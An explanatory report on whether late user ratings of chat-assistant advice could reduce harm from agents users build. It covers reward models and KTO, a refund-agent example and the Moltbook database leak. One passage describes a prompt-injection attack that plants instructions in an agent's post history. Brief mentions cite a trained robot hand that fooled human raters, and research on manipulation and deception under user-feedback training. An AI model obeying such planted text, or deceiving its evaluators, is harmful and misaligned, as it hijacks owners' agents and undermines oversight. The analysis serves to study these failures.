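# Whether later user feedback on chat assistance can reduce harm from the agents users build

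## How a rating becomes training, and how chat help becomes a running agent

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. They usually have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each reply, and sometimes a box for comments. Companies can use those ratings when they train later models. Many people also ask chat assistants for help building software, and some of that software keeps acting on its own after the builder closes the chat. Any damage it does comes days or weeks after the conversation, when the builder has already rated the advice or forgotten about it. Whether such late feedback could make future models less likely to contribute to this damage depends on how companies use ratings in training and on what has to happen before a user gives a late rating.

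Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks a chat assistant for a script that connects a language model to the shop's inbox and payment account, so that the model can read complaints, decide which ones are fair and send refunds. She tries the script on two test orders, sees both refunds go through, and clicks thumbs-up. Three weeks later she reads her bank statement and finds several large refunds for goods that customers never sent back. The script let the agent send refunds of any size without her approval.

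The assistant gave her *chat assistance*, meaning advice, code or instructions that a model gives a person in conversation and that the person then uses outside it. She then ran a *user-built agent*, which is software that a user assembles with a model's help and that then acts by itself. (OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents more narrowly, requiring a language model that manages the work, tools that reach other systems, and instructions. It excludes simple chatbots.) The lost money was *downstream agentic harm*, meaning damage that such an agent's actions or flaws cause after deployment, to its builder or to others. Her thumbs-up was an *immediate rating*, which a user gives during or just after the conversation, before anyone knows the consequences. If she changed it to a thumbs-down after reading the bank statement, that would be a *late rating*.

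The same OpenAI guide covers the missing safeguard, listing "authorizing large refunds" among the actions that should trigger human oversight until there is some confidence in the agent. But two small test refunds could not have revealed the gap, and working code often hides a serious flaw. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 186 feature requests from real open-source projects. Each request described only the wanted feature, and the team tested function and security separately. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the SWE-Agent framework, produced working solutions for 57% of the tasks and secure ones for 11.8%, so roughly four in five of its working solutions had a security flaw. That model is now old, but *SecureVibe* (2026) still describes vulnerabilities in working code as a growing concern.

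### From a click to a changed model

A company first trains a base model on a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order. The company fine-tunes the base model on examples of good responses, then applies reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, one or more *reward signals* score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

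People cannot score every response that training produces, so companies build a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how people would rate a reply. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break the whole procedure into three steps: collect feedback, fit a reward model that imitates it, and optimise the chat model against the reward model. In the common version, paid annotators see two replies to the same prompt $x$ and pick the better one. The reward model $r$ then learns scores whose difference predicts the choice,

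$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

A thumbs-up comes with no second reply to compare against, so a reward model that learns from user ratings needs a different target. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built one at Meta from heart-shaped "Love" reactions in the company's chatbot. Each training example held up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label $s$: 1 if the user had left a heart, 0 if not. The model outputs a probability $p$ that the reply will get a heart, and training minimises the binary cross-entropy

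$$-\big[s\log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\big].$$

A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 if the reply received a heart and about 2.3 if it did not, so confident mistakes change the model most. Once trained, the model can score replies that no user has seen.

The input in this data ends with the reply, so it includes neither the refunds nor the bank statement from the shop owner's case. A late rating could only change the label on the same text. In Meta's scheme, a label of 0 covers both replies that users disliked and replies that they read without reacting.

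User ratings are also rarely the only reward. Han and colleagues combined theirs with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI, which added thumbs data to the mix for a 2025 update of its GPT-4o model, writes that the relative weighting of the signals shapes the behaviour that comes out. In simplified form, training looks for a model $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

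Each $r_k$ is one reward and $w_k$ is its weight. The last term is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference model from which this stage of training began. Meta's team gave each reward its own set of prompts instead of adding up all three scores on every reply, but the weights still set how much each reward counts. So even a perfectly accurate late rating matters only as much as the weight on user ratings allows, and it shares that weight with all the immediate ratings.

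### Learning directly from thumbs

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that skips the reward model and learns directly from replies that are each marked desirable or undesirable. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) chose KTO for their experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* because companies get thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free, which is mostly not true of paired comparisons.

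The core quantity is a log ratio,

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which compares the probability that the new model gives to reply $y$ with the probability that the reference model gives to it. At the start the two models are identical and the ratio is 0. If the new model becomes twice as likely to write the reply, it rises to about 0.69; if half as likely, it falls to about −0.69. A thumbs-up pushes the ratio up and a thumbs-down pushes it down. The owner's immediate rating therefore makes the script with no refund limit more probable in future, and her late rating would make it less probable.

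How hard each rating pushes depends on a value function,

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{if desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{if undesirable,}\end{cases}$$

which training tries to make as large as possible. The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the new model has drifted from the old one overall. If the model raises the probability of a liked reply in some blunt way, $z_0$ rises too and nothing is gained, so it has to find what made that particular reply good.

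The curve $\sigma$ is flat at both ends, so an example whose ratio lies far from $z_0$ hardly changes the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this partly useful, since an example that is very hard to fit may be mislabeled, but they warn that KTO can also ignore data that is hard to learn but necessary. A late thumbs-down could be ignored in this way. If hundreds of builders have given a quick thumbs-up to refund scripts without a limit, training may already have pushed the ratio for such scripts well up. One returning owner's thumbs-down would then fall on the flat part of the curve, where it is hard to distinguish from a misclick.

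The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ offer a partial remedy. The paper recommends keeping $\lambda_D n_D / \lambda_U n_U$ between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ count the desirable and undesirable examples. With ten thumbs-ups for every thumbs-down, each thumbs-down would get between about 6.7 and 10 times the weight of a thumbs-up, and the paper suggests going higher where avoiding harm matters most. But this increases the weight of every thumbs-down equally, including those about a tiresome tone. A company could favour the late ones only if it knew which they were.

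KTO's mathematics doesn't require ratings to come quickly. Ethayarajh's *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO* gives "sale made" and "no sale made" as examples of usable labels, and a company learns these outcomes only after the conversation has had its effect. KTO could use the owner's late thumbs-down as easily as her early thumbs-up. Getting a truthful rating into the dataset is harder.

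### Six conditions

The owner's loss can make a later model less harmful only if six conditions all hold. Their chances multiply, so the overall chance can be small even when each condition is fairly likely.

Builders have to notice harm before they can report it in later feedback. The shop owner's missing money shows up on a statement, but other problems can be harder to see. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 publicly running applications written almost entirely by AI coding tools and found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of them. The process took four separate AI audits of each application, attempts to confirm that an attacker could exploit the reported flaws, and human review. It reduced 11,150 raw reports to 1,186 real vulnerabilities. Because the study covered web applications, and a vulnerability is not yet an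 incident, the 91% figure doesn't estimate how often user-built agents do harm. It does suggest that software can have many flaws its owner hasn't noticed, even when it seems to work. One of the applications, a healthcare platform, exposed the information of its customers, who had no way to rate the builder's chat.

Casper and colleagues treat this as a general limit of human feedback, because people cannot judge what they do not see. In one experiment they describe, annotators watched flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same to the annotators as grasping it. Williams and colleagues add that users may reward a reply whose bad effects appear only later, a problem they call myopia.

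After noticing the harm, the builder must trace it to the chat reply. The owner could just as easily blame dishonest customers, the payment service, her own instructions, or the model that reads her inbox. Deng and colleagues were able to check each application's version history to confirm that AI had introduced a given flaw. Someone who pasted a script from a chat three weeks ago and has edited it since may have no such history.

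*Returning.* She can go back and rate the conversation only if it still exists and its rating buttons still work. She also needs a reason to do so when recovering the money and fixing the script are more urgent.

The company must record the late rating with the conversation it refers to, and then use it. If the new click overwrites the old one and the system saves no date, nobody can later tell whether a rating was a first impression or a considered verdict.

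The label must identify the real fault. A thumbs-down applies to the whole reply, and so does KTO's log ratio, so training lowers the probability of the sound payment code along with that of the omission that did the damage. The owner might type "no limit on refunds" into a comment box, which is far more informative, but KTO in its basic form uses only the thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If the fault was in her own later edits, the thumbs-down would penalize a good reply.

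The lesson from a rating needs to generalise, because the next builder will probably not ask for a refund script. They may want an agent that deletes old files or orders stock, and the useful lesson is to put a human check before actions that are costly or hard to undo. Training on the owner's rating could instead teach the model only to add limits to refund scripts, or to refuse to write them. *SecureVibe* suggests that varied supervision across planning, coding and testing strengthens secure behaviour more than extra coding examples do, and that hints help most where the agent lacks the skill to learn from outcomes alone. A late thumbs-down is outcome feedback that contains very little information.

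### Better advice, or a better model inside the agent

If all six conditions hold, harm might fall in two ways. First, the assistant may give builders better advice, so that the next shop owner gets a script with a refund limit, whichever company's model her agent runs on. Second, the model behind the assistant may behave better when it makes the decisions in an agent. A more careful later version, reading the shop's inbox, might stop at an unusually large claim and ask the owner, even though her script never told it to.

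Better advice doesn't change scripts that are already running unless their builders come back for a revision. If a newer model behaves better when it runs inside an agent, existing agents can improve once their owners switch to it. This also requires the training to generalise further, because the rating was for something the model wrote for a person, and the behaviour that has to change is how it uses a payment tool.

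When Zhao and colleagues prompted coding agents to consider specific security risks, security improved but functional correctness fell by 7 points. A builder who rates code by whether it runs would presumably have rated the safer version lower. There is some evidence that training can improve both security and correctness. The training recipe in *SecureVibe* raised the rate of secure solutions by 6.9 points on one benchmark and the rate of working solutions by 13.6 points on another. However, its training signals came from security planning and testing, not from user ratings.

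Ratings can also be useful without training a model on them. OpenAI looks at aggregate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it tries a candidate model on a small number of users, and Han and colleagues recommend checking a new model's predicted reaction rate before release. A late complaint has to meet fewer conditions to be useful for monitoring than for training, because staff can trace it and identify the real fault themselves, and no model has to generalise from it.

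In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained that it had become worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company at first found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problem. It eventually found three causes, all changes to the product around the model: a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. The company credits users' reports with letting it find and fix them. If it had turned the same complaints into thumbs-downs for training, it would have penalised the model's replies for faults in the surrounding product.

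## A system built with AI help that failed after launch

The shop owner's case is invented, but a similar real one happened in early 2026. Moltbook is a discussion site, laid out like Reddit, where AI agents post and people are only supposed to read. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht had an AI agent build it. Within four days of the launch, outsiders found that anyone on the internet could read and rewrite almost everything in its database.

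### From a request to a live site

According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, Schlicht bought a new Mac mini, installed OpenClaw, and described a Reddit-like network to which only agents could post directly. OpenClaw is free software that lets a language model carry out tasks using its owner's computer and accounts. Platformer dates the start of the work to Wednesday 28 January. *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box* (Lichtenberg, 2026) dates the launch to the same day, while according to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Matt Schlicht built Moltbook in a weekend* (2026), he built it over a weekend. Either way, the work took a few days at most. Two days after the launch, more than 10,000 agents had joined.

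"Moltbook is run and built by my Clawdbot," Schlicht said in The Verge's *There’s a social network for AI agents, and it’s getting weird*, using an earlier name for OpenClaw. This doesn't reveal which model wrote Moltbook's code, because TechCrunch's *Meta acquired Moltbook, the AI agent social network that went viral* describes OpenClaw as a wrapper for models such as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. The two fullest accounts of the flaw, the security firm Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* and 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*, don't identify the model either. TBPN Digest mentions that Schlicht has used the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code but doesn't tie either to Moltbook. Anyone who wanted to send feedback to improve the responsible model would not know which company to contact.

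The case is also a borderline example of chat assistance. Schlicht gave instructions in conversation, but the agent wrote and ran the code itself. People usually talk to OpenClaw through apps like WhatsApp or Slack, so he may never have seen the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that a company puts under replies in its own product. But an ordinary chat assistant could have left the same flaw, so what a rating button would have recorded is still a useful question.

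User feedback at launch would have recorded very little. Schlicht has said that he "didn't write one line of code" for the site, an approach known as vibe coding. Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it’s worrying experts* quotes him as saying of his agent, "I have no idea what he's doing." He could judge only whether the site loaded and whether agents could join and post, which they could, in large numbers. A thumbs-up would have been an honest rating of everything he could see, but it would have counted in favour of the code with the security hole.

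### The missing rules

Moltbook kept its data in Supabase, a hosted database service. On such a site, the visitor's browser can query the database directly, using a key in the page's publicly readable code. Exposing this key is normal because it only identifies the project. The protection comes from Row Level Security, a set of rules the database applies to each request to determine which rows the requester may read or change. With the rules in place, a stranger who requests the table of agents gets an empty list or a refusal, but Wiz requested it and received the agents' secret login tokens.

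Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, found the hole separately and demonstrated it to 404 Media. He said Moltbook had either never turned on the rules for that table or never written any. Two database commands would have protected the tokens. Neither account gives a date for the mistake, but if the rules were never in place, the hole existed from the time the table went live.

A missing permission rule is hard for a builder to notice because it never causes a request to fail. In testing, a site without the rules may even seem to run slightly more smoothly than one with them. The mistake is also hard to rate, because it was something all the replies left out.

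Wiz counted about 4.75 million exposed records. They included 1.5 million login tokens, each enough to take over an agent's account, and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations contained working credentials for other services, such as keys to people's OpenAI accounts. Wiz also reported 35,000 exposed email addresses, while a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026) gives "more than 6,000 owners". The difference is explained by a second table, which held 29,631 addresses of people waiting for a developer product. The 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, roughly 88 each.

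### How the news reached the builder

Before he found the open database, O'Reilly had contacted Schlicht, apparently about a different weakness, and offered to help. Schlicht replied, "I'm just going to give everything to AI," and asked him to send what he had. O'Reilly sent instructions meant for the AI. He heard nothing back for a day, and during that time he found the database. 404 Media confirmed the problem by using the database to update O'Reilly's Moltbook account, with his permission.

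Wiz's researchers found the key within minutes of browsing the site as ordinary visitors. They messaged Schlicht on X at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and reported the missing rules at 22:06. The first fix, at 23:29, closed the tables of agents and owners. The second, at 00:13, covered private messages and votes. Wiz then found that strangers could still edit any post, which a third fix stopped at 00:44. At 00:50 it found that the developer waiting list was still open, and that was closed by 01:00. The repair took four rounds and just under three hours. Each round depended on someone testing the site again and naming the tables that were still exposed, which is detail a thumbs-down can't convey.

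By that night Schlicht was better placed to give a late rating than almost any other builder. He knew about the harm, the conversation in which he built the system was only days old, and because AI had written all the code, the flaw had to come from that conversation. He met the first two conditions, noticing the harm and tracing it to its source, because strangers had told him what was wrong. No account mentions whether he rated anything.

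He also had reasons to be pleased with the help. TBPN Digest describes investors phoning while he was on air, and Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reports that Meta bought the site in March. A builder who sells a quick project could sincerely rate the assistance as excellent, even knowing everything about the leak. A late rating measures how things turned out for the person giving it, so hindsight may not change the rating when the harm is to other people.

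If Schlicht did pass O'Reilly's instructions to the agent, the conversation would contain a description of a specific fault followed by a request to fix it, which is better evidence than any feedback button could provide.

Experts divided the blame in different ways. In *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026), Wiz's Gal Nagli says of Schlicht that "he didn't do any security at all in the database". Ami Luttwak, a Wiz co-founder, told Reuters that people who vibe-code often forget the basics of security. Both remarks blame the builder. In its own write-up, Wiz puts some of the blame on the tools, which it says don't yet reason about access controls on a developer's behalf, and proposes that assistants switch on Row Level Security by default whenever they set up a Supabase database. That proposal is close to an ideal training lesson because it names the behaviour to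 change and applies to every later project of the same kind.

### People with no button to press

Schlicht was the only person who could rate the conversation in which the system was built. The 17,000 owners and the people on the waiting list had never seen it. Many of the owners could complain through their own assistants, but those complaints would have been attached to the wrong conversation and possibly to another company's model.

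O'Reilly described an attack that would have produced this error. In Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*, he explains that someone holding an agent's token could plant instructions in its post history, which the agent would later read as its own earlier words and follow. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that an agent reads. The owner would see a trusted agent suddenly misbehave and give it a thumbs-down, while any thumbs-up on the code that let the attacker in would remain in place. Neither Wiz nor 404 Media reports that anyone did this maliciously.

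The channels that did work were open to people outside the conversation. Private disclosure was the fastest, and it let Wiz check each repair. Press coverage and incident trackers reached the agents' owners, who needed to know that their tokens had been public. One tracker entry, BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication*, advised users to assume that their credentials had leaked and to watch their agents for posts they hadn't authorised. That advice mattered because closing the database does not disable tokens that someone has already copied. O'Reilly told Gizmodo he assumed that Moltbook had not replaced the tokens, though according to other accounts the site reset every one.

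Moltbook had its own feedback channel, a forum that agents on the site started for bug reports. According to TBPN Digest, they filed structured error reports there, which Schlicht credits with speeding up repairs. But agents could only report errors they encountered, and a database that grants every request doesn't return errors.

Formal reporting can also fail. At Lovable, a company whose tool builds apps from written descriptions, someone reportedly submitted a flaw through a bug-reporting programme in March 2026, but the report was marked as a duplicate. According to Borecraft (2026), the company responded only after public disclosure in April.

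The larger weakness of these channels for changing future models is that they don't reach the model's developer. Wiz sent its messages to Schlicht, who could repair Moltbook, and not to whichever company had trained the model. That company could still use the published account. It could ask its model to build a hundred small sites on Supabase, check whether a stranger can read each database, and train on the results, without any user ratings. Nagli told Nolan that Wiz had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications, so one careful report could substitute for feedback that many builders never gave.

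Outside researchers, however, tend to examine systems that are already famous. O'Reilly and Wiz examined Moltbook because much of the technology press was writing about it. Nobody is going to audit a small online shop's refund script, and if the owner doesn't report the fault, probably no one will. The case for late ratings is strongest for private systems like this, which are too obscure to interest a security firm.

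### The refund agent in numbers

The figures below are illustrative, not measured. They show how the conditions combine to affect how many such reports might arrive.

Take 1,000,000 conversations in which someone builds an agent like the shop owner's. Let a fraction $f$ of 1% lead to a harmful fault. Of those builders, a fraction $n$ of 30% notice the harm; of those who notice, $t$, also 30%, trace it to the chat; and of those, $r$, 1%, go back and rate it. The expected number of late ratings is

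$$L = N f\,n\,t\,r = 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.01 = 9.$$

Ten thousand faulty conversations, then, yield nine late complaints. If users rate 0.1% of conversations at the time, about the rate of reactions in Meta's chatbot, the same conversations will already have 10 immediate ratings, most of them favourable if the code ran. If nine of those are thumbs-up and one is thumbs-down, the late complaints bring the totals to nine thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down, so the ratings of the faulty advice are still roughly tied.

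The ratio of late to immediate ratings on faulty conversations is

$$\frac{L}{I} = \frac{n\,t\,r}{q},$$

where $q$ is the immediate rating rate and $I = Nfq$. Here it comes to 0.9. Neither the number of conversations nor the fault rate appears in it, so a company with a hundred times as many users gets a hundred times as many late ratings and the same near-tie. More users would help staff who read individual complaints, since 900 reports are far more informative than nine. They wouldn't change the balance of votes that training sees.

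The formula is a simple product, so doubling any factor doubles the result. Some factors could plausibly change more than others.

| Assumption | Base value | Low value | Late ratings | High value | Late ratings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chats with a harmful fault | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 | 5% | 45 |
| Builders who notice | 30% | 10% | 3 | 90% | 27 |
| Noticers who trace it to the chat | 30% | 10% | 3 | 90% | 27 |
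| Tracers who return to rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 | 10% | 90 |

The return rate matters most. Noticing and tracing each start at 30%, so neither can much more than triple, and if every builder did both, there would still be only 100 late ratings. The return rate starts so low that it could grow tenfold and nine in ten of these builders would still leave no rating. It may also be the easiest to change, since a company could ask builders a month later how their project turned out. The base value of 1% is already generous, because it assumes that people who return are ten times as likely to rate as people who have just finished a conversation. At the ordinary 0.1%, we would expect fewer than one late rating.

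The Moltbook case suggests that the 30% estimate for how many faults builders notice is too high. If half of all faults hurt only outsiders, and builders hear about just 5% of those, the overall share they notice falls from 30% to 17.5%, and the number of late ratings falls from nine to about five.

The nine ratings also wouldn't all concern the same mistake. If they were spread evenly over ten kinds of fault, such as missing refund limits or open databases, each kind would get 0.9 ratings on average. If the ratings arrive independently, a given kind would have a 41% chance ($e^{-0.9}$) of getting none.

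Some builders also blame the chat wrongly. The other 990,000 conversations gave sound advice, but suppose that 3% of those builders later run into trouble from some other cause, 10% of them blame the assistant, and 1% of those return to rate it. That makes about 30 mistaken late ratings, against nine correct ones. Wrong blame is the rarer reaction, but it produces more ratings because sound conversations are so much more common.

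Late ratings can still help a reviewer find faulty conversations. If one immediate rating in ten is a thumbs-down, whether the conversation was sound or faulty, there would be 100 immediate thumbs-down, one of them on a faulty conversation. That is the same 1% a reviewer would find by picking conversations at random. Adding the 39 late ratings brings the total to 139 thumbs-down, ten of them on faulty conversations, or about 7%. A reviewer would still read about thirteen irrelevant complaints for each relevant one, down from ninety-nine. If the company had also saved the dates, the reviewer could read only the 39 late ratings, nearly a quarter of which would point to a real fault.

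### Harm that surfaces after the window closes

The calculation so far lets builders return whenever they like. In practice there is some window after which a late rating can't count, because the conversation is gone or the company has already assembled its training data. (Retention rules differ between companies.)

A simple model treats the time $T$ between the conversation and the first visible harm as exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 days. This assumes that harm is equally likely to surface on any given day, however long the agent has been running, which suits a refund script waiting for its first dishonest customer. The share of harms that surface within $w$ days is

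$$P(T \le w) = 1 - e^{-w/60}.$$

A 30-day window catches 39% of the harms and would cut the nine late ratings to between three and four. A 90-day window catches 78%, and catching 95% takes about 180 days. These figures depend heavily on the assumed average time for harms to surface. A 30-day window catches nearly all of them if that average is a week, but 15% if it is six months. Moltbook's flaw came to light in about three days, but few systems have so many outsiders examining them.

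Even without a fixed cut-off, builders forget, delete conversations and lose interest. If the chance that a builder can and will still return shrinks as $e^{-T/30}$, averaging over all the possible delays gives

$$\frac{1/60}{1/60 + 1/30} = \frac{1}{3},$$

so gradual forgetting alone would reduce nine late ratings to three.

A company that collects feedback for only 30 days may also fail to notice that the window is too short. In this model, the harms that surface within those 30 days take about 14 days to appear on average. The company would see most of its late complaints arrive within two or three weeks and could reasonably conclude that 30 days was enough, even though 61% of the harms had yet to appear.

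## What AI companies say they do with ratings

If the shop owner clicks thumbs-down three weeks later, the AI company's published terms partly determine what happens next. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all explain what data they receive with a rating and whether they may train on it. They explain much less about old conversations, and none describes treating a late rating differently from an immediate one.

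### What a thumbs-down sends

When a user rates a reply in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the company receives the surrounding conversation as well as the reply. This helps in the owner's case, because a reviewer could see that she never asked for a refund limit and that the assistant never suggested one.

Rating a response can also give the company permission to train on the conversation. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation attached to a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) makes the same exception for users who have turned off Keep Activity. The consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists training among the uses of feedback and doesn't exempt users who opted out. Users who opted out because their chats contain customer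 records or payment keys have a good reason not to rate responses, and agents with access to such data can do a lot of damage.

The table compares the terms as they stood in mid-2026.

| Product | What the company receives | How long it keeps it | Link to the account | May it train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Whole conversation | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, even after an opt-out |
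| Claude, personal | Whole conversation | Up to 5 years | Removed before use | Yes, with no exemption after an opt-out |
| Gemini app, personal | Conversation and content from connected apps | Up to 3 years | Removed from reviewed feedback | Yes, even after an opt-out |
| Claude for Work, Claude API | Whole conversation and model settings | Up to 5 years | Removed before use | Yes, though business data is otherwise exempt by default |
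| OpenAI API | Conversation up to the rating, from one test page | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, if the organisation has turned feedback on |
| Claude Code, `/feedback` command | Full history, including code | 5 years | Not stated | Yes for business accounts, unclear for personal ones |
| Claude Code, session survey | Only the rating | Not stated | Not stated | No |

Removing the link to the account protects users, but it makes a complaint left in the wrong chat hard to connect to the original one. Suppose the owner can't find the old chat, so she opens a new one, describes the missing money and clicks thumbs-down there. Anthropic does not combine feedback with a user's other conversations, so it would have her complaint without the script unless she pasted it in. The thumbs-down would also count against the new reply, which may have been good advice on how to stop the refunds.

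Feedback may also lack evidence of the harm. Anthropic excludes raw content from connectors, which let Claude read other services, unless someone has copied it into the conversation. If Claude had examined the refund log through a connector, a reviewer might see its conclusions but not the log. Google does collect content from connected apps along with feedback.

### Business accounts and deployed agents

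Each time a customer complains, the script behind the owner's agent calls a model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, rather than through a chat window. OpenAI doesn't train on API data by default. Its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes only one API rating button, a thumbs-down in the Playground, a web page where developers try out prompts. The button appears only if the organisation's owner has switched it on. The live agent's refund decisions don't pass through the Playground, so nobody can rate them there.

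She can still rate the ChatGPT conversation that produced the script. But that conversation contains no record of what the script did later, and the API calls don't refer back to the conversation. None of the three companies describes a way to link the two, and often the only link is the builder's memory. The conversation and the API calls may even be with different companies, since anyone can ask ChatGPT for a script that calls Claude.

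Anthropic's business customers have a thumbs-down button in the chat product. The commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company treats a click as permission to train on the conversation, which it would not otherwise do. The owner of a team account can turn the feedback buttons off for everyone on the account.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* rule out using paying customers' prompts and responses to improve its products, but Google asks some developers to vote between two replies. According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), it records the conversation, both replies, the vote and the model responsible, then disconnects these from the developer's account before reviewers see them. Recording the model is useful for late complaints, but developers have to vote on the spot, so they can only give an immediate rating.

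Google promises companies that use Gemini through Workspace, its office software, that no human will review their content. Its policy on ratings is less clear, because it refers Workspace users to whatever terms appear when they submit general feedback. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* says that people with school accounts and some work accounts can't add comments to a rating in the Gemini app. An employee with one of these accounts whose agent had failed could click "Bad response" but couldn't explain why.

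Claude Code has clearer terms than most. Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that the tool sometimes asks, "How is Claude doing this session?" and that the answer sends only a rating. The tool may then ask to upload the transcript, which Anthropic keeps for up to six months. A builder who wants to report a fault in detail has to type the `/feedback` command, which sends the full history, including code. Anthropic can't use the ratings or the uploaded transcripts for training, unlike the `/feedback` reports.

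Cursor relies more on a general privacy setting. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on prompts, code and editor actions when Privacy Mode is off. Cursor's *Privacy and data* adds that Privacy Mode is on by default for teams. ConductAtlas' *AI Training Data Opt-In (Inputs and Suggestions)*, a summary of Cursor's privacy policy, lists content that users report as feedback among the exceptions to Cursor's default rule against training.

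### Returning to an old conversation

Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default. Nearly all the harms in the earlier model would surface by then, since they take 60 days on average. With Keep Activity off, chats last 72 hours, and 5% of the model's harms would surface in that time. Even a builder who noticed a harm after two days might send the wrong text, because Google says it collects the last 24 hours of chats as context for feedback, and those might not include the script.

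Claude Code keeps transcripts on the user's own computer for 30 days by default, so that people can resume old sessions. A 30-day window caught 39% of harms in the earlier calculation. Users can extend the period, but they would have to think of doing so before anything went wrong. Anthropic keeps its own copy for five years if the user has a personal account and allows training. But *The Coding Agent Data Deal* (Data Leverage, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, users had no web page where they could see those transcripts. Anthropic could therefore keep the transcript of a faulty session for years after the user had lost any practical way to point it out.

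OpenAI and Anthropic don't state in their terms on ratings whether the buttons under a reply in an ordinary chat eventually stop working. None of the three companies explains what happens when someone changes a rating. If the latest click replaces the first, the owner's thumbs-down would at least cancel her mistaken thumbs-up, but it would have no effect if only the first click counts.

Google's rating form has a list of reasons and a comment box, but no question about what happened after the conversation. The owner could describe the refunds in the comment. She could also add the outcome to the old chat before rating it, since Google receives the conversation along with the rating. This might not work in OpenAI's Playground, where a thumbs-down shares the conversation only "up to that point" and could leave out anything she had added below the faulty reply.

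### Rating buttons in practice

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay, is the most detailed recent study of feedback buttons. The team inspected 40 products with generative AI features, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that 32 let users give feedback on those features. Next, 24 eBay staff, among them designers, engineers and lawyers, each assessed three products against 11 usability criteria. Finally, the team built a clickable prototype and watched 13 eBay users try to use it to report imagined problems.

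Many feedback tools were hard to find. Some appeared only when the user hovered over a reply or held a finger on it, and others were inside menus. Labels such as "Report" and "Downvote" didn't make clear what the user was supposed to judge, and some lists of reasons contained jargon like "overactive refusal". Companies often described how feedback would benefit their models but gave users little reason to provide it. Most of the products gave no indication of what would happen to the feedback.

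The prototype had a bold label above the thumbs, a form with eight optional reasons and a comment box, and a thank-you message with an "Unsend" link that stayed up for six seconds. Participants readily used the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant replies. When the imagined problem was more serious, some skipped them and looked for a reporting menu or customer support, or wanted to tell the chatbot directly. The shop owner might do the same, because she has lost money and a thumbs-down looks like a way to grade an answer.

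If she did open the form, she would have trouble classifying her problem. The listed reasons covered faults such as inaccuracy, bias and technical problems, and participants took the safety option to mean mainly physical danger. A script that worked as written and gave away money doesn't fit any of these well. Frik and colleagues recommend adding an "Other" option and keeping the comment box, which would at least let her explain what happened.

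The team also recommends that companies accept one submission per reply and then disable the thumbs, because participants were confused about what a second click on a used thumb would do. An "Unsend" link gives users six seconds to take back a hasty click, but that doesn't help a builder who learns three weeks later that her rating was wrong. Builders who rated the script when it first ran could not correct their ratings, and only those who had not yet rated it could give a late rating. The team does suggest that future research test an option to edit feedback. For late ratings, a better design would keep the first rating and let the user add a second, dated one.

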